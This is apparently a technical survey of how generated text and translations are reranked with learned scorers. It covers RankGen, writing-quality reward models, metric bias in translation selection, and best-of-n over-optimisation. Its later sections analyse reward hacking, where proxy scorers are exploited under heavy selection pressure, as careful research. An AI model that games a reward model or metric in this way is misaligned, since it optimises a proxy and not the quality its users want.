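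In beam search, the system keeps two prefixes, draws ten 20-token extensions for each, and keeps the two that RankGen scores highest. RankGen therefore has 20 new tokens to evaluate at each step, whereas the DAS discriminator had one. Generating one nucleus sample took 0.8 seconds, generating and reranking 20 took 2.5 seconds, and beam search took 5.9 seconds. Nearly all the extra time was spent generating the candidates.

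Beam search with RankGen raised MAUVE much more on Wikipedia (from 77.3 to 90.2) than on books (from 77.4 to 79.9), a difference the average doesn't show. With an 11-billion-parameter generator that had already trained on books, the score for books fell slightly, from 92.6 to 92.2.

Human readers did not see the same difference. English teachers and writers compared RankGen's beam search with single nucleus samples for 200 openings, with three readers judging each pair. The majority preferred RankGen in 74% of the book pairs and 75% of the Wikipedia pairs, or 74.5% overall. The preference was stronger for the smallest generator (81%) than for an 11-billion-parameter one (68%), apparently because a better generator leaves RankGen less to correct.

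When the readers preferred RankGen, 81% of their explanations mentioned how the continuation related to the opening, such as its relevance or continuity, and only 4.7% mentioned less repetition. In one example, a nineteenth-century character speaks angrily in dialect. The nucleus sample continued with "my love" in a modern style, while RankGen's choice kept the angry tone and archaic style.

These results support fit as a useful target, but in the human comparison RankGen had many candidates to select from, while the other method had only one. Comparing RankGen with selection by shared words would have shown how much readers gained from RankGen's extra computation. Some readers also noticed factual errors in the texts selected by RankGen, since a text that fits can still be false.

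### Learning quality from professional edits

A scorer needs examples of better and worse writing to learn quality. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses 1,282 paragraphs by language models, each paired with a professional writer's edited version. The writers made about eight edits per paragraph, and each version had a quality score from 1 to 10. The team used 1,000 pairs to train the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) to predict a paragraph's score and to choose the better of two. Its best version was a bidirectional classifier, which suits finished paragraphs.

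An edited paragraph keeps most of its original content, so the two versions differ mainly in what the editor thought needed fixing, such as clichés or needless explanation. But the edited version also contains more human writing. A scorer could therefore learn to reward human phrasing instead of quality.

The researchers tested for this with a benchmark of 4,729 judgments from five collections. They included Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, which is in effect a discriminator trained on origin alone. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the human preference in four of the collections:

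| Scorer | Human against AI text | AI drafts and edited versions | Human against human text | Texts by AI models, judged by crowds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM | 99.8% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 51.0% |
| Pangram | 100.0% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 90.3% | 54.2% | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 55.4% |

The origin detector always picked the better text when a human-written text was better than an AI-written one, but it was close to chance everywhere else in the table. When both texts were human-written, origin could not distinguish them, yet WQRM still picked the better one about two thirds of the time, so it had learned more than how to detect origin.

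The overall accuracies, 74.3% for WQRM and 65.0% for Pangram, overstate how well Pangram, the detector, judges quality. Pangram scored 100% on the human-against-AI collection, so the human text must have been preferred in essentially every pair, and recognising origin is enough to solve that collection. On the other four collections, WQRM averages 67.9% and Pangram 56.2%.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, preferred the AI text to the human text in over 90% of pairs. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised its overall accuracy only from 40.9% to 54.3%. The reward model Skywork was right 93% of the time on a standard test for reward models but 60.5% of the time here, so its skill at judging helpful answers did not carry over to judging prose.

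### Selecting the best of 20 edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues next used WQRM to choose among revisions. They took 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing text, half by GPT-4o and half by Llama 3.1. A model trained on the professional edits produced 20 revisions of each draft by finding and rewriting weak phrases. WQRM scored the revisions, and the researchers dropped any that scored below the draft.

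Nine professional writers then ranked three versions of each text without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, a random revision 2.09 and the original draft 2.26. Selection therefore helped more than revision alone. The comparison may understate the effect of selection, because the random revision came from those that WQRM had scored above the draft.

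Writers also agreed with WQRM more often when the score difference was larger. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring version only 55% of the time when the scores differed by no more than half a point, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Across all pairs, agreement was 66%. A system could therefore disregard small differences and, for example, keep the shorter of two versions whose scores differ by 0.2 points.

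A later experiment in the same study shows how a quality score can again come to reflect a text's origin. The researchers added to the training data 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, each scored 7.5. They based these scores on who wrote the paragraphs and where they appeared, without rating the paragraphs themselves. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models between 4.8 and 6.6 with short prompts. With detailed prompts, the best language models rose to about 7.0, but the students scored 8.6.

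Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that language models were far behind trained writers. The scores cannot show whether this is true, because a model trained on these labels may reward signs of a literary author and penalize signs of AI. Readers who compare texts without knowing who wrote them provide better evidence.

### Quality scorers since 2025

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) used WQRM to test whether the less predictable wording of human writers is associated with higher quality. Less predictable text did score higher, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.109 for machine text and slightly less for human text. Making machine text as unpredictable as human prose would therefore probably do little to improve its quality.

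Later scorers often focus on stories. *StoryAlign* (2026) cites an earlier collection of 43,827 human-labeled preference pairs, over 30 times as many as in WQRM's collection of edits. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) tests its reward model on 500 story pairs judged by expert screenwriters. The stories in each pair share a narrative context but differ in dialogue, pacing or plot, so a scorer has to judge more than individual sentences.

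*POLARIS* (2026) argues that a trained reward model reduces writing quality to a single number and goes out of date as the generator changes. It instead uses a language model to grade each story against a rubric, a written list of criteria such as predictability and cliché. Training also caps the total reward, so a story cannot keep earning more by doing better on the rubric.

Such limits address problems like those that appeared when Guerreiro trained a generator against a creative-writing reward model. Characters began exchanging lines that sounded profound but contradicted each other, and stories ran past 2,000 words with one epilogue after another. The training procedure added a penalty for the dialogue at step 10 and one for the length at step 25.

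*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) aligns the rubrics it uses as a training reward with human experts. People can read a rubric and remove a bad criterion, which they cannot do with the weights of a classifier. But if a rubric comes from comparing expert writing with machine writing, some of its criteria may describe differences between the two that have nothing to do with quality.

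Rubrics can also miss qualities that make creative work good. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes Zou and Xu's objection that a rubric fixes its criteria in advance, while good creative work can be valuable in ways nobody anticipated. They instead train a model on reasoning that experts wrote while judging creative work. This may capture judgments that experts can apply to a particular text but cannot state as general rules.

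### Blind comparisons of human and AI prose

Recent reading experiments test the assumption that more human-like prose is better. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task, given 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style. The researchers also gave the task to 30 copies of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on the complete works of a different author.

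The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose the better-written excerpt from each pair without knowing who had written it, though the writers never judged their own work. This is how often each group chose the AI text:

| AI text | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| From prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| From fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |

(The first row converts the published odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82 into percentages.)

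Whether readers preferred human or AI text depended on both the model and the reader. Trained writers strongly preferred human text to text from prompted models, but they slightly preferred text from fine-tuned models to their fellow writers' text. General readers preferred the AI text in both cases. The texts were short imitations of famous authors, not pieces in the writers' own styles, and the models date from 2024. The results do not compare AI text with the famous authors' own prose.

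Readers' reasons help explain the difference. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, found that lay judges mostly mentioned clarity, flow, organisation or how easy a text was to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) concludes more generally that what counts as good writing depends on the reader, and that averaging everyone's ratings hides real differences in taste.

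General readers also agreed with one another less than trained writers did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, general readers scored 0.08 for the prompted models and 0.12 for the fine-tuned ones, while trained writers scored 0.41 and 0.67, respectively. A reward model trained on general readers' votes would learn a weak average preference that may describe few of them. This may also partly explain why WQRM, which learned from professionals, was near chance at predicting crowd votes.

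A popular quiz in *The New York Times* gave a similar result on a larger scale. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI passages. According to *Problems with AI prose*, a blog post about the quiz, Claude Opus 4.5 had rewritten each human excerpt in its own voice. The quiz therefore mainly tested wording, since the content came from the human passages. Readers split evenly on the literary fiction comparison, which used an excerpt from *Blood Meridian*. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the critic Max Read calls the quiz a defective experiment whose results people overinterpreted, though he thinks most people probably do prefer well-prompted AI prose when they see it out of context.

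Readers can judge a text differently when they read more of it. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), keen fiction readers read human and AI translations of an 8,000-word book excerpt. They preferred the human translation, even though they could not reliably tell which was the machine's. Readers can prefer human work without recognising it as human, and a short passage may not contain the qualities that matter over 25 or 30 pages.

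### When origin is a useful guide to quality

Human origin predicts quality only when machine text has faults that the intended reader dislikes. In the imitation experiment, trained writers compared excerpts from writers and prompted models, and their odds of choosing an excerpt for quality were about seven times lower if Pangram scored it "certainly machine" rather than "certainly human". Clichés accounted for some of this effect. General readers showed no such aversion, and the trained writers' aversion disappeared when the models were fine-tuned.

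If a discriminator is trained only on whether a person or a model wrote the text, the same score could therefore improve one system and damage another. Steering a cliché-ridden generator towards human-like text would probably please expert readers, but doing the same to one of the fine-tuned models could move it away from text that both groups had preferred.

Even a perfect origin discriminator cannot rank texts by quality. Suppose humans write a dull sentence three times as often as the generator does, and a brilliant sentence exactly as often. The dull sentence scores about 1.1, the natural logarithm of three, and the brilliant one scores 0. Correcting the generator's probabilities with these scores would reproduce human writing in its usual proportions, dull sentences included. If the 2018 committee had fully achieved this with its corpus of novels, its output would have resembled the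 work of an average unpublished novelist.

Human and machine stories also differ in more than style. *StoryScope* (2026) analysed 51,336 AI-generated stories and found that their narrative choices still distinguished them from human fiction, even with differences in surface style removed. A stronger discriminator could therefore learn to recognise plots typical of AI as well as phrases. Some of these narrative choices may make a story worse, but others may be harmless or even popular with readers, and the labels "human" and "machine" don't show which are which.

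Developers can bring "human-like" closer to "good" by choosing which humans supply the examples. A discriminator trained on prize-winning fiction will reward different text from one trained on hotel reviews. But it will still reward any feature that the prize-winners share and the generator lacks, such as the vocabulary of an earlier decade. The discriminator can't rely on these differences if both texts in each training pair have the same origin, such as two human versions of the same scene that experts have ranked. Such pairs are much more expensive to collect, because someone whose taste the developers want the discriminator to learn must judge each one.

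## Reranking machine translations with learned quality scores

Translation suits reranking because the source sentence largely determines what the output should mean. Candidate translations often differ in only a phrase or two, so scoring can focus on those differences. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Quit While You're Ahead* that nearly all the top systems in recent rounds of WMT, an annual translation competition, used reranking, either while translating or to prepare training data.

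### The oracle gap

A list of candidates often contains a better translation than the one beam search returns. The German word "Bank" can mean a bank or a bench. Suppose a human translated "Die Bank war nass" as "The bench was wet", and a generator proposes three candidates:

| Candidate | Generator's probability | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The bank was wet | 0.40 | 60 |
| The bench was wet | 0.25 | 100 |
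| The bench is wet | 0.10 | 80 |

Beam search returns the most probable candidate, which scores 60. An oracle, an imaginary ranker with access to the human translation, returns the candidate that scores 100. This 40-point difference is the oracle gap. A reranker that chose "The bench is wet" would close half of it.

The gap overstates what a real reranker could achieve, because the oracle favors candidates that happen to match the human translation's wording or even repeat its mistakes. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined expert error annotations from WMT and found errors in 19% to 87% of human reference segments, depending on the year and language pair. In all three language pairs from 2024, at least one machine system outscored the human translation.

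### Learning to rank a list of candidates

Lee, Auli and Ranzato (2021), in *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a reranker on lists of 50 beam-search candidates. They started from XLM-R, a multilingual model with 270 million parameters. The reranker takes the source sentence and one candidate as input and outputs a score, oᵢ. Training converts the scores for a whole list into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(oᵢ) / sum of exp(oⱼ), and compares them with a target distribution:

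target for candidate i = exp(bᵢ/T) / sum over the list of exp(bⱼ/T)

Here bᵢ is the candidate's BLEU score, rescaled so that the best candidate in the list has 1 and the worst has 0. T is a temperature, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.5. If the quality scores in the example above were BLEU scores, the rescaled values would be 0, 1 and 0.5. The targets would then be 9% for "The bank was wet", 67% for "The bench was wet" and 24% for "The bench is wet". The loss is

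loss = −sum over the list of targetᵢ × log pᵢ

The training loss is smallest when the reranker's distribution over the candidates matches the target distribution, so the reranker learns to rank the whole list, not just to pick the best candidate. When translating new sentences, the system adds the generator's log-probability to the reranker's score, with a weight tuned on separate data.

The researchers compared this with noisy-channel reranking, which combines the generator's probability with those of two other models. One is a language model for the target language, and the other translates in reverse and estimates how probable the source is given the candidate. These are the BLEU scores:

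| Task | Beam search | Noisy channel | Discriminative reranker | Both | Oracle | Gap closed by the discriminative reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 27.7 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 37.4 | 39% |
| English to German | 26.6 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 35.9 | 26% |
| Russian to English | 34.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 47.0 | 22% |
| English to Tamil | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 11% |

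The discriminative reranker did about as well as the noisy channel while using roughly half the computation. Neither helped much with Tamil, where the generator was weak and even the oracle scored only 9.5.

Human raters confirmed part of the gain. On 750 German sentences, they rated the combined system above beam search for 149 and below it for 82, with 519 ties. They rated it above the noisy channel alone for 123 and below it for 108, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

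Hiding the source sentence from Lee and colleagues' reranker lowered BLEU on German by only 0.2 points, compared with the 1.9 points that Bhattacharyya and colleagues found. The drop was likely smaller because Lee and colleagues' final score also includes the generator's probability, which already depends on the source.

Reranking improved translations more when there were more candidates to choose from. A reranker trained on lists of 50 gained 1.4 BLEU points over beam search when it chose among five candidates and 3.4 points when it chose among 200. A reranker trained on lists of only five still gained 3.2 points with 200 candidates.

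The reranker overfitted easily because it gets only one training signal per sentence pair, whereas a translation model learns from every token. When Lee and colleagues trained it on only the 326,000 human-translated German–English pairs, its gain on validation data fell from 2.9 BLEU points to 0.9. To prevent this, they created more pairs by machine-translating millions of English sentences into German. Starting from a pretrained model contributed 0.8 points. The reranker helped less as the generator improved, adding 1.5 points when the generator had also trained on the extra pairs.

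To check whether the reranker had merely learned to raise BLEU scores, the researchers trained another version on translation edit rate (TER), which measures how many edits would turn the output into the reference, so lower is better. On German, the BLEU-trained version scored 31.5 on BLEU and 54.1 on TER, while the TER-trained one scored 30.7 and 53.5. Each did best on the measure it was trained on, but most of the improvement carried over to the other. This is a weak test, because both measures compare words with the same reference.

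### Quality estimators and minimum Bayes risk decoding

Learned metrics offer a better target than word overlap. BLEURT and COMET are neural networks that estimate the rating a human would give a translation. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022) explains that BLEURT and COMET scores agree with human judgements more closely than BLEU scores do. But both metrics compare the translation with a reference translation, which a system doesn't have when it translates a new sentence.

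Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, compared several solutions. A quality estimator predicts the human rating from the source and the candidate alone, so a system can simply return the candidate with the highest prediction. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead uses the generator's other translations as substitute references. For a candidate y and M other translations y₁ to y_M, it computes

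expected utility of y = (1/M) × [u(y₁, y) + … + u(y_M, y)]

where u is a metric such as COMET, and returns the candidate with the highest result. ("Risk" is the opposite of utility, hence the name.)

For the three translations of "Die Bank war nass", let u be the share of words that match in the same position:

| Candidate | Match with the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The bank was wet | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.625 |
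| The bench was wet | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.750 |
| The bench is wet | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.625 |

The method returns "The bench was wet", although the generator assigned a higher probability to "The bank was wet". It works here because candidates tend to share correct parts but not errors. If the third candidate had been "The bank is wet", the method would have returned "The bank was wet". Minimum Bayes risk decoding therefore cannot correct a mistake that most candidates share.

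Minimum Bayes risk selection also requires many more calls than quality estimation. A quality estimator scores 100 candidates in 100 calls, while comparing every candidate with every other takes 9,900. The extra calls matter less with large generators, because generation takes much longer than selection. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, generating up to 512 candidates took an average of 53.5 seconds per segment, and minimum Bayes risk selection took 1.4 seconds.

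Fernandes and colleagues tested two further methods. Their tuned reranker adds up the scores of four quality estimators and the generator's log-probability, with weights chosen to maximise COMET on validation data. A two-stage version uses the tuned reranker to shorten the list and then applies minimum Bayes risk decoding. In the table, each cell gives the COMET score followed by the average human rating from 1 to 5:

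| Method | English–German, large generator | English–Russian, large generator | English–German, small generator | English–French, small generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.580, 4.28 | 0.536, 3.62 | 0.303, 3.68 | 0.481, 3.92 |
| One quality estimator | 0.601, 4.19 | 0.621, 3.25 | 0.407, 3.67 | 0.555, 3.63 |
| Tuned reranker | 0.628, 4.33 | 0.644, 3.65 | 0.472, 3.90 | 0.639, 4.05 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with COMET | 0.636, 4.27 | 0.624, 3.66 | 0.448, 3.79 | 0.613, 4.05 |
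| Two-stage | 0.642, 4.30 | 0.674, 3.72 | 0.501, 3.83 | 0.661, 4.09 |

Selecting translations with a single quality estimator raised COMET scores but lowered human ratings on every task, though on one task the rating fell by only 0.01. The estimator, COMET-QE, is closely related to COMET, so COMET probably made many of the same mistakes. Expert annotators found the same problem in the Russian translations, where they counted 80 critical errors with the estimator, compared with 49 with beam search and 45 with the tuned reranker.

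The other three methods clearly helped the small generators. With the large generators, only the two-stage method on Russian improved the human rating by a statistically significant amount. When the researchers drew candidates by unrestricted sampling, every ranking method did worse than beam search in most cases, so they used nucleus sampling for the large models and beam search for the small ones.

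All these methods score finished translations. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) instead trains an estimator on translations in which annotators have marked the faulty words, so that it can score partial translations and guide the search.

### Metric bias

Selecting translations with a metric raises that metric's scores more than it raises translation quality. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) call this metric bias in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They compared the scores with human ratings and found that neural metrics also overrate translations selected with a different neural metric.

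Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, measured the effect with Tower-v2, a language model specialised in translation. For each English segment, the model wrote 20 Chinese candidates, and minimum Bayes risk decoding picked one. MetricX is another neural metric, on which lower scores are better, and chrF measures overlap in short sequences of characters:

| Metric used for selection | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
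|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

The translations selected by each metric scored highest on that metric. Selection by COMET improved MetricX slightly but lowered BLEURT, chrF and BLEU. The lower overlap scores (chrF and BLEU) alone do not prove that the translations were worse. On the other three language pairs in the study, COMET and BLEURT rose together.

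The distortion is clearer in individual translations. Even when a translation's chrF score did not change, selecting by COMET raised its COMET score by almost two points on average. In ordinary comparisons between systems, a lead of that size corresponds to about a 95% chance that humans prefer the higher-scoring system. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores instead of chrF.

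This bias affected the 2024 WMT competition. A version of Tower-v2 that used COMET for selection came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking. Human judges ranked the systems differently, putting GPT-4 first for English to Chinese. The organisers had used two metrics other than COMET for the automatic ranking, but one of them, CometKiwi, belongs to the same family.

Language models used as judges have the same weakness. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, one such model, to select Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

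More recent experiments show what happens as the list grows. Chen and colleagues generated candidates eight at a time and stopped once the best score from CometKiwi, a quality estimator, had barely changed over a set number of batches. The table shows the results for Hy-MT2, a 2026 translation model, on the 2024 test set. A separate language model, Gemma 4, judged the errors in each translation, and scores closer to zero are better:

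| Stopping rule | CometKiwi | chrF++ | MetricX | Gemma 4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 stable batches | 0.829 | 48.77 | 2.98 | −2.03 |
| 8 stable batches | 0.832 | 48.54 | 2.96 | −2.06 |
| 16 stable batches | 0.834 | 48.19 | 2.96 | −2.16 |
| Always 512 candidates | 0.837 | 47.67 | 2.98 | −2.37 |

With longer lists, the estimator's own score kept rising, MetricX hardly changed, and the other two measures got worse. The shortest search was also nine times as fast as the full one. The other two generators showed this pattern less consistently. For Qwen3, the weakest of the three, the judge rated the full list about the same as the shorter ones or slightly better. A strong generator probably makes fewer real errors for the estimator to filter out, so more of the ranking changes come from the estimator's mistakes.

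Minimum Bayes risk decoding with COMET outperformed the quality estimator on the same 512 Hy-MT2 candidates, scoring 49.86 on chrF++ and −1.79 from the judge. A quality estimator can select a strange translation by wrongly giving it a high score, but minimum Bayes risk decoding favors translations that resemble the other candidates.

### Combining several metrics

Combining metrics that make different mistakes can reduce the effect of each metric's errors. One way to do this is to rank the candidates by each metric and choose the candidate with the best average rank. Kovacs and colleagues used ensembles of metrics in minimum Bayes risk decoding, and human evaluators rated the resulting translations above those selected by a single metric. The success of the tuned reranker in Fernandes and colleagues' study also suggests that combining metrics helps, although that reranker included the generator's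 probability as well.

How much an ensemble helps depends on how far its members' errors agree. If k metrics have errors of variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, then

variance of the average error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k

Suppose each metric's error has a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging four metrics reduces this to 5 if their errors are independent, but only to 7.9 if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, averaging more metrics could never reduce it below about 7.1.

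Neural metrics often share training data and architecture, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Pombal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations. Some of that correlation arises because both metrics respond to real quality, so 0.75 is not a direct estimate of ρ.

Several metrics handle wrong names poorly. Kim and colleagues replaced names in reference translations with others of the same type, such as one painter's with another's, and left the machine translation unchanged. A reliable metric should not score the translation higher against the wrong reference than against the correct one. xCOMET did so in 27% of cases and MetricX in 23%, their worst results on any of seven kinds of error. The older metric chrF did so in 98%. When the researchers used the altered references to rank nine translation systems, up to eight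 of the 36 pairwise comparisons reversed.

This matters for minimum Bayes risk decoding because its references are machine translations, which may themselves contain wrong names. Suppose three metrics give a correct translation 80 points each. They give an awkward one 90, 60 and 65, and one with the wrong name 82, 81 and 83. Ranking by the first metric alone would put the awkward translation first. Averaging all three lowers its score to 72 but puts the translation with the wrong name first, at 82. Adding a fourth metric that also fails to penalize wrong names would not help.

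Ensembles can also be unreliable for evaluating a system that used a metric to select its translations. For the 2024 WMT systems, Pombal and colleagues calculated how well different scores reproduced the human ranking of Tower-v2 against its strongest competitors, where 1 means perfect agreement. COMET, the metric used to select Tower-v2's translations, scored 0.678. An ensemble of four other metrics scored 0.648 when averaged for each system and 0.676 when averaged for each translation.

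The paper's own correction, MintAdjust, reached 0.685. It learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics' scores on translations selected without COMET, then replaces the inflated scores with its predictions. For example, if translations with a certain set of other scores usually have a COMET score of 85, a selected translation with the same set counts as roughly 85, even if its COMET score was 88. Across all competitors, however, MintAdjust and COMET were practically tied at 0.828. The other metrics are partly inflated too, so a prediction based on them cannot remove the whole bias.

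A useful addition to the ensemble has to be accurate about something the existing members miss, and being different from COMET is not enough. An ensemble of only overlap metrics scored 0.549 across all competitors, compared with 0.834 for one that used all the reference-based metrics except COMET. To catch wrong names, a separate check could compare the names in each candidate with those in the source sentence.

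## Best-of-n selection and over-optimisation

Best-of-n selection draws n complete outputs and returns the one with the highest score. It is the simplest setting for studying over-optimisation, because n alone determines the amount of search. When translation systems chose from up to 512 candidates, the scorer's rating kept rising after other measures of quality had begun to fall.

### Why the highest score carries a large error

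Each score is the sum of two parts:

score = quality + error

The error is whatever the scorer gets wrong about that output. Suppose a scorer rates four answers:

| Answer | Quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 5 | +3 | 8 |
| D | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The scorer's errors average zero, but best-of-4 returns C, whose score is three points too high and whose quality is below the average of 5.5. An output can get the highest score because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, so the selected output's error tends to be positive. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

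Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculated how much of a high score is real when quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and error have equal variance, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. When both standard deviations are 1, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs has an average score of 2.5, with 1.25 from quality and 1.25 from error. If the standard deviation of the error is 2 instead, the average score rises to 3.9 but the average quality falls to 0.8. Under these assumptions, a larger n never lowers the average quality of the selected output, so a decline would require errors that behave differently.

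### Light and heavy error tails

The tail of a distribution describes how often extreme values occur. With a light tail, such as the normal distribution's, the chance of an error above a given size shrinks at least exponentially as the size grows. With a heavy tail, it shrinks more slowly, so very large errors occasionally occur.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that, when errors are independent of quality, the effect of selecting outputs above a score threshold depends on the tail of the error distribution. If that tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the tail is heavy and much heavier than that of quality, expected quality falls back to the generator's average, because extreme scores then almost always come from extreme errors.

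The table compares normally distributed errors with a crude imitation of heavy-tailed ones, in which the scorer is exact except that it hugely overrates one output in 1,000. The overrated outputs have a quality of 0, the generator's average, and one is always selected if the pool contains any. Quality has a standard deviation of 1.

| n | Average quality of the winner, normal errors | Average quality of the winner, rare huge errors |
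|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The scorer with rare huge errors is better for small pools but useless for very large ones. Testing it on a few hundred ordinary outputs would probably not reveal the problem.

Real reward models may have light tails. Kwa and colleagues used one to score 16,000 responses by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that raising its probability to 1% would require a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 13.35 nats from the original generator and would increase average reward by about 0.02.

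The independence assumption is harder to defend. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model learns to reward length, and selection then favours answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Because the errors grow with length, which selection increases, quality can fall even if the errors have no heavy tail.

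### Measuring selection pressure

Researchers usually measure selection pressure by the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's ordinary ones. For best-of-n, the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If all possible outputs are ranked by score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best, a single draw is equally likely to land at any rank. The best of n draws has probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u, since the other n − 1 draws must all rank lower. The logarithm of this density is log n + (n − 1) log u. The winner's average log u is −1/n, so the average of the whole expression is log n − (n − 1)/n.

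| n | KL (nats) | Highest possible win rate against one ordinary draw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The win rate is the chance that the selected output scores higher than a fresh draw. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this rate cannot exceed n/(n + 1).

They also showed that the KL formula, commonly believed to be always exact, is in general only an upper bound. It is exact if scores never tie and no single output has a noticeable probability. Suppose a generator has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-4 returns the better one 15 times out of 16, so the divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, but the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000.

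The formula differs from the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. If δ is one in a million and n = 16, the difference is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore reliable for long answers, which are rarely sampled twice, but it may overstate the optimisation pressure on short translations or one-word replies.

### Gold reward models

Finding the point where quality starts to fall takes many quality ratings, and human ratings are expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, held back some of the comparisons for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then selected answers by proxy score and measured the gold score of those answers. A version of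 GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters generated the answers.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the gold scores for best-of-n:

gold score = d × (α − βd)

α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly over-optimisation sets in. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). If, for example, α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score is 0.90 for n = 16, peaks at 1.00 for n = 147, and falls to 0.95 for n = 1,000 and 0.66 for n = 60,000. Choosing an n that is several times too small therefore costs little in this example.

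The researchers chose the formula using data for n up to 1,000, then found that it also fit data for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more selection. Proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

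Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the design to a gold model with 70 billion parameters and measured the effect of training data more precisely. In their theory, quality has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain from selection is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further selection cannot raise the limit. Since K is roughly log n, the useful pool size grows roughly in proportion to M, but the gain grows very slowly. If p is 1, increasing M from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the limit by only 11%.

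The tests used 600 to 300,000 comparisons and pools of up to 8,192 responses. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The trend persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

Both studies measure how well a proxy imitates a gold reward model, so they cannot detect faults that the two models share or cases where the gold model's scores differ from people's preferences.

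### When true reward rises and then falls

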